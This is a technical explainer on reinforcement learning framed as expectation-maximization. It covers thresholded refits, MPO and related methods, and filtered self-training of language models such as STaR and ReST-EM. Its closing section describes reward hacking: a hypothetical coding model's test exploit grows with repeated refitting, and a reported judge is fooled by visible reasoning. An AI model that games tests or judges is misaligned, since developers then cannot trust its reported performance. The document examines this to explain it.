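Here I is the action-influence, the squared ratio of Q's standard deviation to its mean, and Ĩ is the same quantity for the proxy. The first factor measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions than the true objective does. The second is the correlation between the true and proxy values, which Russo calls *alignment*. A proxy does better than the true objective if it gains more in influence than it loses in alignment. If the correlation is negative, greater influence does more damage.

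The choice between A and B illustrates both cases. One refit to the true objective raises the average payoff by 0.056. If the player instead keeps only the runs that paid more than 4, all the runs of A pass and 40% of the runs of B do. The standard deviation of the proxy values is then 43% of their mean, compared with 11% for the true values. The alignment is 1, so the gain is 3.9 times as large as with the true objective, and one refit raises the average payoff to 4.71. If she keeps only the runs that paid more than 9, the standard deviation is 100% of the mean, but the alignment is −1, so the average payoff falls by 0.5, nine times the gain from the true objective.

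With more than two options, alignment can take any value between these extremes. Russo demonstrates this with 100 levers whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and follow beta distributions. One lever has parameters 18 and 2, so it averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. Each of the other 99 has two equal parameters drawn between 0.3 and 0.7, so it averages 0.5 but most of its payoffs are near 0 or 1. The player starts by pulling all the levers equally often.

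Refitting to the true objective raises the special lever's share of the pulls from 1% to 1.8%. With a threshold of 0.8, the special lever's reward passes 92% of the time and the others' about 30%, so its share rises to 3%. With a threshold of 0.99, its reward passes only 1.5% of the time and the others' about 7%, because this threshold favors a lever that often gives almost 1 over one that reliably gives 0.9. The special lever's share falls to 0.2%. Thresholding switches from helping to harming at a threshold of about 0.97.

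The first refit at a threshold of 0.99 lowers the average payoff by less than 0.004, which would be easy to miss. Repeated refitting does more damage, because the loop would settle on one of the most volatile levers and earn 0.5, when it could have reached 0.9. Russo's example is stylized, and the useful range of thresholds depends on the payoffs, so the example gives no general rule for setting a threshold.

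Russo connects these results to earlier warnings by Paster and colleagues (2022) and Yang and colleagues (2023) that conditioning on very high returns can mean relying on luck. Their warnings covered methods including Decision Transformers, which learn to predict the action that preceded a given return. The user specifies a high return and takes the action the model predicts. In the example, an exact model given a target return of 10 would always choose B.

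In longer runs, a threshold can also make the best action depend on the rewards so far. A player who needs a total of 15 from two choices should take A the second time if her first choice gave a reward of 10, and B if it gave 5. Her policy can learn this only if the state includes the running total. With exponential weights, the state can leave out the total, because the exponential of a sum is a product and the factor for past rewards is, on average, the same for every action.

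Maximizing the chance of reaching a high threshold is sometimes the right goal. If the player can try five times and keep only the best payoff, the best of five tries averages 9.2 at B and 5 at A. B is also the better choice if she owes 10 and smaller amounts are of no use to her.

Many learners keep a fixed fraction of their best runs instead of setting a threshold. The threshold then moves with the policy, but the choice of fraction raises the same problem. If the player keeps the best half of her runs, the first refit raises the probability of A to 0.6, and later refits move it towards 1. If she keeps the best fifth, every kept run paid 10, and the first refit eliminates A. Refitting favors A if she keeps more than 40% of her runs, which is the chance that B pays, and favors B if she keeps less.

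## How does maximum a posteriori policy optimization use the same two steps?

Exponentially weighting individual returns can lead the loop to favour gambles, but exponentially weighting each action's average return does not. *Maximum a posteriori policy optimization* (MPO), which Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced in 2018, alternates an E-step and an M-step like the earlier methods. Its E-step, however, exponentiates estimates of each action's average return (Q-values), and both steps limit how far the policy can move.

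### A bound with the dynamics held fixed

MPO starts from the same model as control as inference. Let O = 1 be the event that a run is "optimal", with a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)/η). For any auxiliary distribution q over runs, Jensen's inequality gives, up to a constant,

log p_π(O = 1) ≥ E_q[R(τ)]/η − KL(q ‖ p(·|π)).

The right-hand side is large when runs drawn from q have high returns and q stays close to what the policy π actually does.

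If q can be any distribution, the best choice is the exact posterior, which changes the dynamics as well as the actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues rule this out by requiring q to have the form

q(τ) = p(s₀) · Π_t q(a_t|s_t) · P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

Only the action probabilities q(a|s) can change, so q is a policy running in the real environment, and E_q[R(τ)] is its actual expected return. An action that leads to a win 40% of the time still does so under q, whereas the exact posterior can make that win almost certain.

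The dynamics also cancel from the KL divergence, which leaves one term for each state along the run. After multiplying by η and adding the discount factor, the objective is

B(q, π) = J(q) − η · E_q[Σ_t γ^t · KL(q(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t))].

In ordinary EM, the E-step closes the gap between the bound and the log-probability, so the M-step cannot lower the log-probability. With the dynamics fixed, q generally cannot match the posterior when outcomes are random, so a gap remains and log p_π(O = 1) may fall. This fall does not matter, because p_π(O = 1) is proportional to the average of exp(R/η), the risk-seeking objective that the method is meant to avoid.

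The two steps raise B instead. Before the E-step, q equals π_k, so the KL terms are zero and B equals J(π_k). The E-step raises B by changing q. If the M-step can reproduce q exactly, it sets π_{k+1} = q, the KL terms are zero again, and B equals J(π_{k+1}). So if the Q-values are also exact, the expected return cannot fall.

### Estimating Q from stored data

MPO stores recorded steps in a *replay buffer*, which includes runs by older policies. The returns from those runs reflect the older policies, so MPO cannot use them directly as returns of the current one. Instead, it trains a neural network to estimate the current policy's Q-values, using a correction called Retrace (Munos et al., 2016).

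For each recorded step, Retrace starts from the network's current estimate and adds the discounted errors found later in the run. The error at a step is

r + γ · E_π[Q(s',a')] − Q(s,a),

the difference between what the step now suggests and what the network predicted. Retrace multiplies each later error by a factor min(1, π_k(a|s)/b(a|s)) for every action in between, where b(a|s) is the probability the action had when the learner took it. If the current policy would rarely take one of those actions, whatever followed it counts for little.

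Training minimizes the average squared difference between the network's output and these targets. The mean of the targets minimizes this average, so good and bad luck average out in Q before the exponential is applied. This holds only as far as the network is accurate. If it overestimates an action that is rare in the buffer, the E-step will give that action more weight, as if it were good.

### The E-step and its temperature

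Maximizing B fully over q would be a reinforcement learning problem of its own, because changing q also changes which states come later. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a shortcut: they choose the q that is best for one step, assuming that the learner returns to π_k afterwards. In each state, this q maximizes

E_q[Q_k(s,a)] − η · KL(q ‖ π_k).

The solution is

q*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp(Q_k(s,a)/η) / Z(s),

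where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions. For any other q, the objective works out as η · log Z(s) − η · KL(q ‖ q*), which is largest when q = q*.

A good value of η depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs from task to task. MPO therefore asks the engineer for a limit ε on the average KL divergence between q and π_k, and finds η by minimizing the dual function

g(η) = ηε + η · Σ_s μ(s) · log Σ_a π_k(a|s) · exp(Q_k(s,a)/η),

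where μ(s) is the share of state s in the buffer. The slope of g is ε minus the average KL divergence. If η is too small, the divergence exceeds ε, the slope is negative, and minimizing g pushes η up until the two are equal.

For the coin-tossing commuter, Q is 0.8 for the train and 0.6 for the car. In a jam, Q is 0.3 for the exit and 0.1 for staying on. With ε = 0.1, the dual gives η ≈ 0.21, and q gives the better action a probability of 72% in both states. The probability is the same because the exponential weighting depends on the difference between the two Q-values, which is 0.2 in each state. A refit weighted by the return depends on their ratio, so it raised the probability of the train only to 57% but that of the exit to 75%. If the commuter adopts q, her expected return rises from 0.7 to 0.750, compared with 0.725 for the refit. A smaller ε would have given a smaller gain.

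When the only choice is between two levers, the KL limit also keeps a small gap between their success rates from slowing learning, because η adjusts until the divergence is ε whatever the size of the gap. A player who starts with equal probabilities and ε = 0.1 pulls the better lever 72% of the time after one round, 90% after two, more than 99.9% after three, and always after four. The return-weighted loop, by contrast, needed about 230 exact refits to reach 99% with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505.

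This speed is dangerous if she has estimated the two rates from data. An error of 0.01 can reverse their order, and she would then become certain of the wrong lever just as quickly.

### The M-step and its prior

The E-step gives weights for actions sampled in particular states. In each state from the buffer, the learner draws several actions from π_k and scores them with the Q network, without having to try them in the environment. The M-step then fits a policy that also covers other states and actions, by maximizing

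Σ_s μ(s) · Σ_a q(a|s) · log π(a|s,θ) + log p(θ).

The first term is the weighted log-likelihood from RWR, and the second is a prior over the policy's parameters θ. Maximizing the two together is called *maximum a posteriori* estimation, which gives the method its name. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a Gaussian prior centred on the current parameters and show that it acts approximately as a penalty on KL(π_k ‖ π). In practice, they replace the penalty with a second hard limit.

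The E-step limit applies only to the weights on the sampled actions, so a network that fits those weights closely could still change drastically elsewhere. The M-step limit applies to the fitted policy itself and, like TRPO's limit, prevents it from dropping an action completely. An M-step that satisfies this limit therefore cannot eliminate an option in four rounds, the way the lever player did.

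For robots, the policy is usually a Gaussian, and weighted fitting tends to shrink its variance too early. In *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, a follow-up to MPO, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) fit the mean while holding the old variance fixed, and fit the variance while holding the old mean fixed. For the robot that tried commands of 2, 4 and 6 with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, ordinary weighted fitting cut the variance from 2.67 to 1.8. Measured around the old mean of 4, the weighted variance is 2.8. It grows because the good commands lie far from the old mean, so the robot keeps exploring in their direction.

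The follow-up also replaces the exponential with other increasing functions of Q, including one that uses only the rank of each action. These functions don't change which action is best when applied to exact Q-values, because each Q-value is already an average over chance outcomes. Applying an increasing function to individual returns before averaging can change which action is best, as the counterexample of Štrupl and colleagues showed.

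MPO's proof of improvement assumes exact Q-values, a fixed η, no prior and sufficiently small gradient steps in the M-step. Under these assumptions, B never decreases and the algorithm approaches a local maximum of B. The experiments used learned Q-values, an adjustable η and limits on both steps, so the proof does not cover the full algorithm.

### Fixed and moving references

In the E-step, q must stay close to a *reference policy*, π_k. MPO replaces this reference after every round instead of keeping the first policy, π_0, throughout.

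Suppose there is a single choice with average reward r(y), η is fixed, and the M-step is exact. Each round multiplies the probability of y by exp(r(y)/η) and rescales, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(k · r(y)/η).

This is the policy that a single round at temperature η/k would give. As k grows, the effective temperature falls towards zero, and the policy approaches one that always takes the best action among those π_0 sometimes takes.

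With a fixed reference, the target is π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/η) in every round, so further rounds change nothing once the learner has fitted it. For two levers that pay 1 and 3 on average, with η = 2 and equal initial probabilities, the target puts 73% of the pulls on the lever that pays 3, for an average payoff of 2.46. With a moving reference, that share rises to 88% in the second round and 95% in the third, and the average payoff approaches 3.

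There is a simple guarantee on the speed. After k rounds, π_k maximizes E[r] − (η/k) · KL(π ‖ π_0) over all policies π. A policy that always makes the best choice has a KL divergence of log(1/D) from π_0, where D is the probability that π_0 gave to that choice. The average payoff of π_k therefore falls short of the best by at most

η · log(1/D) / k.

With several states, the Q-values change from round to round, and the exponent contains their sum:

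π_k(a|s) ∝ π_0(a|s) · exp([Q_0(s,a) + … + Q_{k−1}(s,a)]/η).

An action that looked bad early on has to regain the probability it lost before it can become the most likely choice, as going right did in the two-step problem.

A moving reference suits someone who trusts the reward and wants to maximize it. A fixed reference is useful if π_0 has qualities that the reward does not measure. For example, developers who fine-tune language models on human preferences often penalize divergence from the model before that training, partly to keep its text fluent, even though the resulting policy does not fully maximize the reward.

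### How MPO performed

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on 18 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, ranging from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. Their main baselines were proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that learns only from fresh runs, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a Q-function from stored data. MPO used the same optimization settings on every task. It reached its best performance in fewer than 1,000 runs on average, or about a million steps, and PPO was ten times slower on several tasks.

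The difference was largest on an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, where PPO needed about a million runs to find a good policy and MPO found one at least as good in about 70,000.

Much of that advantage probably comes from reusing stored data, which is unrelated to EM. A comparison with a policy-gradient variant is a better test of the two steps. The variant kept the Q network and the sampled actions but replaced the automatic KL limit with a hand-set bonus for randomness. It performed well when Abdolmaleki and colleagues tuned the bonus for each task, but no single setting worked across tasks. The constrained steps therefore seem to have helped mainly by removing the need for this tuning.

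MPO did less well on five Atari games, where it used the same settings as on the robot tasks. It matched C51, a leading method at the time, on Pong and scored lower on the other four. On Q*bert it scored 10,317, compared with 23,784 for C51 and 13,455 for a human player.

The follow-up method handled 31 control tasks with the same settings. It solved three obstacle courses with one data-collection process, where earlier work had used 32 to 128. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues removed the KL limits from the M-step on a task where a humanoid has to stand up, learning became unstable and final performance was much lower.

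### What related methods exponentiate

Several related methods also fit a policy using exponential weights, but they differ in whether the exponent contains an average or one sampled outcome. Many of them use the *advantage*, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Subtracting V(s) divides every weight in a state by the same factor, so it does not change the target probabilities in that state.

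*Relative entropy policy search* (REPS), which Peters, Mülling and Altün introduced in 2010, chooses a joint distribution over states and actions. It limits the KL divergence from the observed distribution and requires the new one to be consistent with the true dynamics. Solving this problem gives each state-action pair a weight equal to the exponential of

[r(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) · v(s') − v(s)] / η,

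where v is a value function that comes out of the dual. The sum over s' is an average over chance. However, a learner who has no model and has seen a pair only once must use the single next state she observed, and a lucky transition then gets too much weight.

MPO keeps the buffer's distribution of states and changes only the action probabilities, which lets it score many actions per state with the Q network. Unlike MPO, REPS doesn't limit how much the fitted policy can change. *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier attempts to combine REPS with neural networks had performed very poorly.

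*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), by Peng and colleagues, describes a simpler method, AWR, which uses one regression to fit V(s) to the returns and another to fit the policy to the recorded actions. The derivation uses the expected return, but the algorithm substitutes a sampled return R, so the weight on a recorded action is exp([R − V(s)]/η). AWR keeps the temperature η fixed and caps the weights so that a few samples don't dominate.

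The reference in AWR is the mixture of old policies in the buffer, which changes more slowly than the latest policy. If the learner has only a fixed dataset, the reference never changes. AWR then stops at a policy that takes the better actions more often than the policy that collected the data, but still sometimes takes worse ones.

V-MPO adapts MPO to learn mainly from fresh runs. It estimates V instead of Q. Its exponent contains an estimated advantage, which is the rewards from a limited number of steps after the action, plus the estimated value of the state reached at the end, minus V(s). V-MPO finds the temperature from a dual like MPO's, limits how much the fitted policy changes, and uses only the half of each batch with the highest advantages. Song and colleagues found that discarding the lower half improved learning substantially.

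| Method | What the exponent contains | Temperature | Limit on the fitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPS | A one-step average, or one sampled transition if there is no model | Set by a KL limit | No |
| MPO | A learned Q, which estimates an average | Set by a KL limit | Yes |
| AWR | A sampled return minus a learned V | Fixed | No |
| V-MPO | A sampled multi-step return minus a learned V | Set by a KL limit | Yes |

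When outcomes are random, this difference can change what a method learns. At low temperatures, AWR without its cap would favor an action with a 40% chance of returning 10 over one that always returns 5, as would any method that weights sampled returns exponentially. MPO with an accurate Q would favor the action that always returns 5.

V-MPO replaces the later part of the return with an estimated value, which averages out the luck in that part but not in the steps before it. On Atari, it used stretches of 63 steps. Even in a deterministic game, the policy's random choices during those steps make the return vary, so the exponent can give extra weight to actions that lead to erratic play. Song and colleagues state that their formalism allows any transformation of the advantages that preserves their ranking. This is safe for true advantages, but the counterexample of Štrupl and colleagues applies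 when the advantages are sampled.

Despite this bias, V-MPO achieved strong results on the benchmarks of 2019. Song and colleagues trained a single agent on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark and compared it with IMPALA, a distributed policy-gradient method, with settings tuned automatically during training. All 24 V-MPO runs, each with different fixed settings, beat the best IMPALA run. In the per-game averages, V-MPO scored higher on 41 games, lower on 13 and the same on three. Neither agent scored any points on Montezuma's Revenge or Venture, where rewards are hard to find by chance, so V-MPO had few successful samples to refit on.

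V-MPO also outperformed IMPALA on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. On a simulated humanoid with 22 joints, V-MPO reached a higher final return than MPO, though MPO needed far less data. On a harder task, in which a humanoid with 56 joints had to jump over gaps using camera images, V-MPO learned poorly without the limit on the fitted policy. None of these tests isolates the effect of exponentiating samples, because MPO and V-MPO differ in other ways.

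Sampled returns have a second weakness, which does not depend on chance. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) considers a buffer in which no state occurs twice, as is typical for robots and camera images. Each state then has only one recorded action. A sufficiently flexible policy fits the data best by giving that action a probability of 1, for any positive weight, so AWR copies both the good and the bad actions of the old behaviour.

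They demonstrated this with a game in which the player flips one of N bits on each of five turns, gaining a point for changing a 0 to a 1 and losing one for the reverse. AWR began to deteriorate at eight bits, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to turn on even one. The remedy, which MPO also uses, is to learn Q, draw several actions in each state, and weight them against one another. With this change, the agent still played well at 30 bits, where the game has about five billion states.

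Kozakowski and colleagues found that, on standard robot simulations limited to 100,000 steps of experience, their method needed less data than AWR and performed about as well as soft actor-critic, a leading method of the time. As in MPO, fitting the critic with squared error averages over random next states before the policy update exponentiates the critic's estimates.

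## How does filtered self-training of language models carry out the loop?

MPO needs a second network to estimate Q. Language model developers often skip this network and fine-tune the model only on the texts it generates that pass a check.

Each token is an action, the model is the policy, and the reward comes once, when a person or program checks the finished text. A program might compare the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run a set of tests on the solution to a coding problem.

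With deterministic dynamics and a deterministic check, one exact refit would be enough for any prompt the model already solves occasionally. Developers still run several rounds because their refits are far from exact.

### Why one round is not enough

An exact refit requires the true frequency of every continuation among the successful texts, but developers usually draw only a few dozen samples per prompt. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, 32 samples have a 28% chance of including a success. At 0.1%, the chance is 3%. A prompt with no successful samples adds nothing to the training data.

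A later round can succeed on such prompts because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on the problems it has solved may also make it better at the others. If its success rate on the 1% prompt rises to 10%, the next 32 samples will include at least one success 97% of the time.

The fitting is also inexact. Developers stop training early because a model that reproduced a few sampled solutions perfectly would have memorized them. After a round, the model therefore still fails on some prompts even though it was trained on correct solutions to them, and another round can reduce these failures.

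### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to write a *rationale*, a few steps of reasoning, before each answer. They had many questions with known answers but only about ten worked rationales for each kind of task. One round of STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, runs as follows.

1. Show the model the worked examples and ask it every training question. It writes a rationale and an answer, always choosing the most probable next token (*greedy decoding*).
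2. For each question it got wrong, ask again with the correct answer given as a hint.
3. Keep the rationales that lead to the correct answer, and delete the hints from the prompts.
4. Fine-tune the original model on these rationales, and use the result in the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the second step *rationalization*. They added it because the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems.

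Addition shows the effect most clearly. Without hints, the model generally did poorly on sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter, which is an example of transfer between prompts. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without rationales.

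On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when only prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger.

The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. STaR scored 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers. After 36 rounds without hints, the training data still covered only a quarter of the problems, and hints added rationales for only another 0.5%. The loop needs some initial successes to learn from, and GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get started even on addition.

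One way STaR departs from plain EM is by using greedy decoding, which produces just one attempt per question, whereas the E-step requires random samples from the successful rationales. If that attempt is wrong, the question contributes nothing, even if the model would have solved it on 40% of random tries.

Hints depart further from expectation-maximization. The posterior in the E-step is the distribution of rationales the model writes without a hint when it gets the answer right. With a hint, the model may write a rationale it would almost never write unaided. Because hinted rationales do not come from the posterior, the M-step can raise the lower bound on success while the success rate falls. Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalization as an *off-policy* estimate, meaning that the samples come from a different distribution than the policy being trained.

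These methods restart from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting. This is compatible with EM if the fit is exact, because the best fit does not depend on where training starts. With an approximate fit, EM's guarantee holds only if the new model fits the kept samples at least as well as the latest model does, and a model trained afresh for a limited time may not.

### ReST

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to translation, where a sentence has many acceptable translations of varying quality. It used Metric X, a reward model that predicts quality from the source sentence and its translation, instead of a right-or-wrong check.

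ReST alternates between two kinds of steps. In a *Grow* step, the model writes many translations of each source sentence, and these join the original human translations in the dataset. In an *Improve* step, the developers keep only the translations that score above a threshold and fine-tune the model on them. They then repeat the Improve step on the same dataset with higher thresholds, which rise from 0.7 to as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so the developers run several Improve steps for each Grow step.

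Higher thresholds leave less data, and large models quickly overfit small datasets. Each Improve step therefore continues training the previous model at a lower learning rate.

In EM terms, each new threshold changes how the samples are weighted, so the Improve steps do not all optimize the same objective. Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold can favour high-variance outcomes when the dynamics are random, but they treat translation as deterministic. A given translation always gets the same score, so a high threshold does not favour risky choices as it did for the player who kept only payoffs of 10. It can still change which sentences are used for training, because a difficult sentence drops out of the last step if none of its translations scores above 0.99.

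On a German-to-English benchmark, the average score on a 100-point scale was 70.9 after ordinary training on human translations. One Grow step and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. On an English-to-Chinese dataset, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points. Metric X was used both to filter the data and to measure these gains, so the gains partly reflect a better fit to the metric. But human raters also judged ReST's translations better than those of the model trained only on human translations.

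### ReST-EM

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST and derived the resulting method, ReST-EM, explicitly from expectation-maximization. They assume that an answer y to a prompt x has a probability of being a good outcome proportional to f(r(x,y)), where r(x,y) is the reward and f is non-negative and non-decreasing. They then build on Dayan and Hinton's argument, weighting each answer by f(r(x,y)).

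Several earlier methods correspond to different choices of f. According to Singh and colleagues, an exponential function gives Peters and Schaal's version of RWR, and a threshold function gives ReST's Improve step. They set f to the reward itself, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the E-step reduces to filtering. They also note that the model generating the samples stays fixed for a whole round, so developers can separate sampling from training, which makes it easier to use large models.

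The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models on two tasks: MATH, with 7,500 competition problems for training, and the introductory part of APPS, with 2,342 coding problems. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every maths problem and 64 to every coding problem. The developers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate. They then fine-tuned on these solutions, starting again from the base model each round.

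ReST-EM improved accuracy on new MATH problems by 5.94 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.34 for the largest. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones. The advantage remained when Singh and colleagues used one solution per problem from each source, so it was not only due to the model writing more solutions.

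More rounds helped on MATH, but with diminishing returns. The largest model reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%, which suggests that sampling again from the improved model helps more than drawing extra samples from the old one. The differences are small, though, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat such runs. In another test, accuracy dropped slightly when they used 4,000 problems instead of 2,000, which they took as a sign of random variation in fine-tuning.

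On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy on new problems fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems rose with every round on both tasks. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would be worse on APPS because it has about a third as many problems as the other task. The EM guarantee covers only the prompts in the training set, so accuracy on new problems can fall without violating it.

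ReST starts each round of training from the previous round's model. Starting from the base model each time instead made little difference on APPS but gave much better results on HumanEval, a separate set of coding problems.

| | STaR | ReST | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Correct final answer | Score above a rising threshold | Correct final answer or passing tests |
| Attempts per prompt | One greedy attempt, plus one with a hint if it fails | Many random samples | 32 or 64 random samples |
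| Human solutions in the training data | A few worked examples in the prompts | Yes, if they pass the threshold | None |
| Starting point for fine-tuning | Original model | Latest model | Original model |

### Which average over prompts goes up?

Suppose the training set has two prompts, an easy one that the model solves 90% of the time and a hard one that it solves 10% of the time. Sampling each prompt 100 times then gives 90 correct answers to the easy prompt and 10 to the hard one. If a developer pools all 100 correct answers, the easy prompt gets 90% of the weight. She could instead average over each prompt's correct answers first, so that both prompts count equally.

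These two procedures climb different objectives. Write V(x) for the success rate on prompt x before the refit and V′(x) for the rate after it. Let G(x) be the average, over the old model's successful answers to x, of the log of how much more probable the refit makes each answer. Applying Jensen's inequality to all the prompts together gives

log [Σ_x V′(x) / Σ_x V(x)] ≥ Σ_x V(x) · G(x) / Σ_x V(x).

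Pooling maximizes the right-hand side, so it cannot lower the mean success rate. Applying the inequality to each prompt separately gives

Σ_x log [V′(x) / V(x)] ≥ Σ_x G(x).

Equal weighting maximizes this right-hand side, so it cannot lower the mean *logarithm* of the success rate.

The change in the log depends on the relative change in the success rate. Suppose the developer can raise either the easy prompt from 0.90 to 0.95 or the hard one from 0.10 to 0.13. Improving the easy prompt adds more to the mean success rate (0.025 against 0.015), but improving the hard one adds more to the mean log (0.13 against 0.03). Equal weighting can also lower the mean success rate. If the easy prompt fell from 0.9 to 0.7 while the hard one rose from 0.1 to 0.15, the mean success rate would drop from 0.5 to 0.425, but the mean log would rise.

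This conflict does not arise if the model can fit each prompt independently, because an exact refit would bring both success rates to 1 under either weighting. The choice of weighting matters when the model has too little capacity or training time to fit every prompt well.

Singh and colleagues begin their derivation with the log of the success rate on a single prompt, which would weight prompts equally, but the objective they then state pools the samples across prompts. They keep at most ten correct answers per prompt, which puts the weighting of the training data between the two. With 32 samples per prompt, the easy prompt would yield about 29 correct answers, cut to ten, and the hard one would yield about three. The ratio of the weights is then about three to one, compared with nine to one under pooling and one to one under equal weighting.

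Using a limited number of samples per prompt also makes equal weighting behave more like pooling. A prompt with success probability V enters the training data only if at least one of its N samples succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1−V)^N. Dividing this probability by V gives the method's weight on a small increase in V.

| Success rate | Pooled | Equal weight, 16 samples | Equal weight, unlimited samples |
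|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 14.9 | 100 |

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, identify the objective behind the middle column. They use the expansion

log V = −[(1−V) + (1−V)²/2 + (1−V)³/3 + …].

Here (1−V)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Raising log V therefore means raising the chance of success in one attempt, plus half the chance of at least one success in two attempts, plus a third of the chance in three, and so on. Averaging over the successes among N samples follows the gradient of the first N terms of this sum. With N = 1, this is the gradient of the ordinary success rate.

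Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that a developer can target the log of the success rate exactly by sampling each prompt until it yields a fixed number of correct answers. For a prompt with a success rate of one in a thousand, this takes about 1,000 samples per correct answer. *SERA* (2026) needs less computation because it fixes the total number of samples and gives more of them to prompts with low success rates. *RL2ML* (2026) develops further objectives for limited samples, ranging from the mean success rate to its log.

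Researchers disagree somewhat about which average is better. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the log, or any other increasing function, to the success rate itself. They note that all of these objectives are equivalent to maximize when there is only one prompt, and that a sufficiently flexible model maximizes all of them by answering everything correctly. Tajwar and colleagues argue for the log because it is the standard objective in supervised learning, where a model learns to predict known labels. Davis and Recht had already questioned this analogy, because the log objective has a natural maximum-likelihood interpretation only when each prompt has a single correct answer, and a maths problem usually has many correct solutions.

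Tajwar and colleagues also offer experimental evidence. They took single gradient steps on fresh samples instead of doing full refits, but gave the prompts the same relative weights as full refits would. A small model learned to solve mazes better with the log-like objective and four samples per maze than with the mean success rate and 128 samples per maze. On GSM8K, a model with 360 million parameters improved faster at first when trained on the mean success rate, but the log-like objective overtook it after about 30 passes through the data. The log-like objective also better preserved the model's chance of finding a correct answer in several attempts.

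These results suggest that equal weighting helps when a model has many hard prompts and enough training time. However, they come from the group that proposed the method, and the largest language model it tested had 4 billion parameters. They also don't show which method is better for a developer who cares only about the average success rate on a known mix of prompts, since pooling directly optimizes that average.

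### What an imperfect check teaches

The loop raises the share of samples that pass the check, whatever the check measures. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem also accepts a solution in which two errors cancel out.

Suppose a model solves a problem with sound reasoning 30% of the time, reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. After one exact refit, 75% of its solutions are sound and 25% are faulty. Both kinds always pass the filter, so further refits don't change these proportions. More refits helped the student with the careless marker only because the marker's errors were random.

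When the fit is inexact, repeated refitting can make a bad behavior more common. Imagine a coding model that makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and passes on 60% of those attempts. The other 1% of the time, it exploits a weakness in the tests and always passes. If its honest attempts never improve, each refit multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1/0.6, and after nine refits the model uses it half the time. Real training would probably improve the honest attempts, which would slow the exploit's growth.

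Zelikman and colleagues found faulty reasoning among STaR's correct answers on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess is right one time in five. Some rationales merely restated the question and asserted that the answer fitted it. Filtering by final answer still seems to have improved the reasoning overall. In a small test limited to questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, 20 crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above the earlier model's than the reverse.

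How developers collect solutions also affects how many faulty ones pass the filter. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced hints with more random sampling, GPT-J produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. On addition, its written steps became nonsense and learning stalled. With PaLM 2, by contrast, Singh and colleagues found that random sampling worked well, while hints led to many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning in preliminary experiments. GPT-J was much weaker, so more of its correct answers under random sampling were probably lucky.

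Learned checks can fail in less visible ways. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, trained voice assistants that reason while they listen and speak. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on examples from a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning, with another language model judging the conversations. The judge scored every trained model higher when the model reasoned during the conversation. But these models completed fewer of the user's requirements when they reasoned, according to checklists written in advance, because reasoning took the place of speech. When Li and Shi hid the reasoning from the judge, most of the apparent advantage disappeared for nearly all the models.

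That stage did not use the refit loop, but it shows what can happen when any method raises a judge's score. In a later stage, Li and Shi filtered complete runs and fine-tuned the model on those that passed objective checks. This corrected some bad habits, but the selection also favoured brevity on every task. The model became worse at questions that require several tool calls in a row, because the checks, though each was objective, did not account for the longer runs these questions need.

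### Use in current training

Developers still use filtered self-training to build language models, usually as one stage among several. Russo describes it as a core component of the training that follows initial learning from text, citing Meta's Llama reports, and notes that DeepSeek used it to stabilize reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1 (2025). *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes Tencent's model for robots and other physical agents. Its training includes two stages of reinforcement learning, followed by fine-tuning on reasoning examples collected by rejection sampling.

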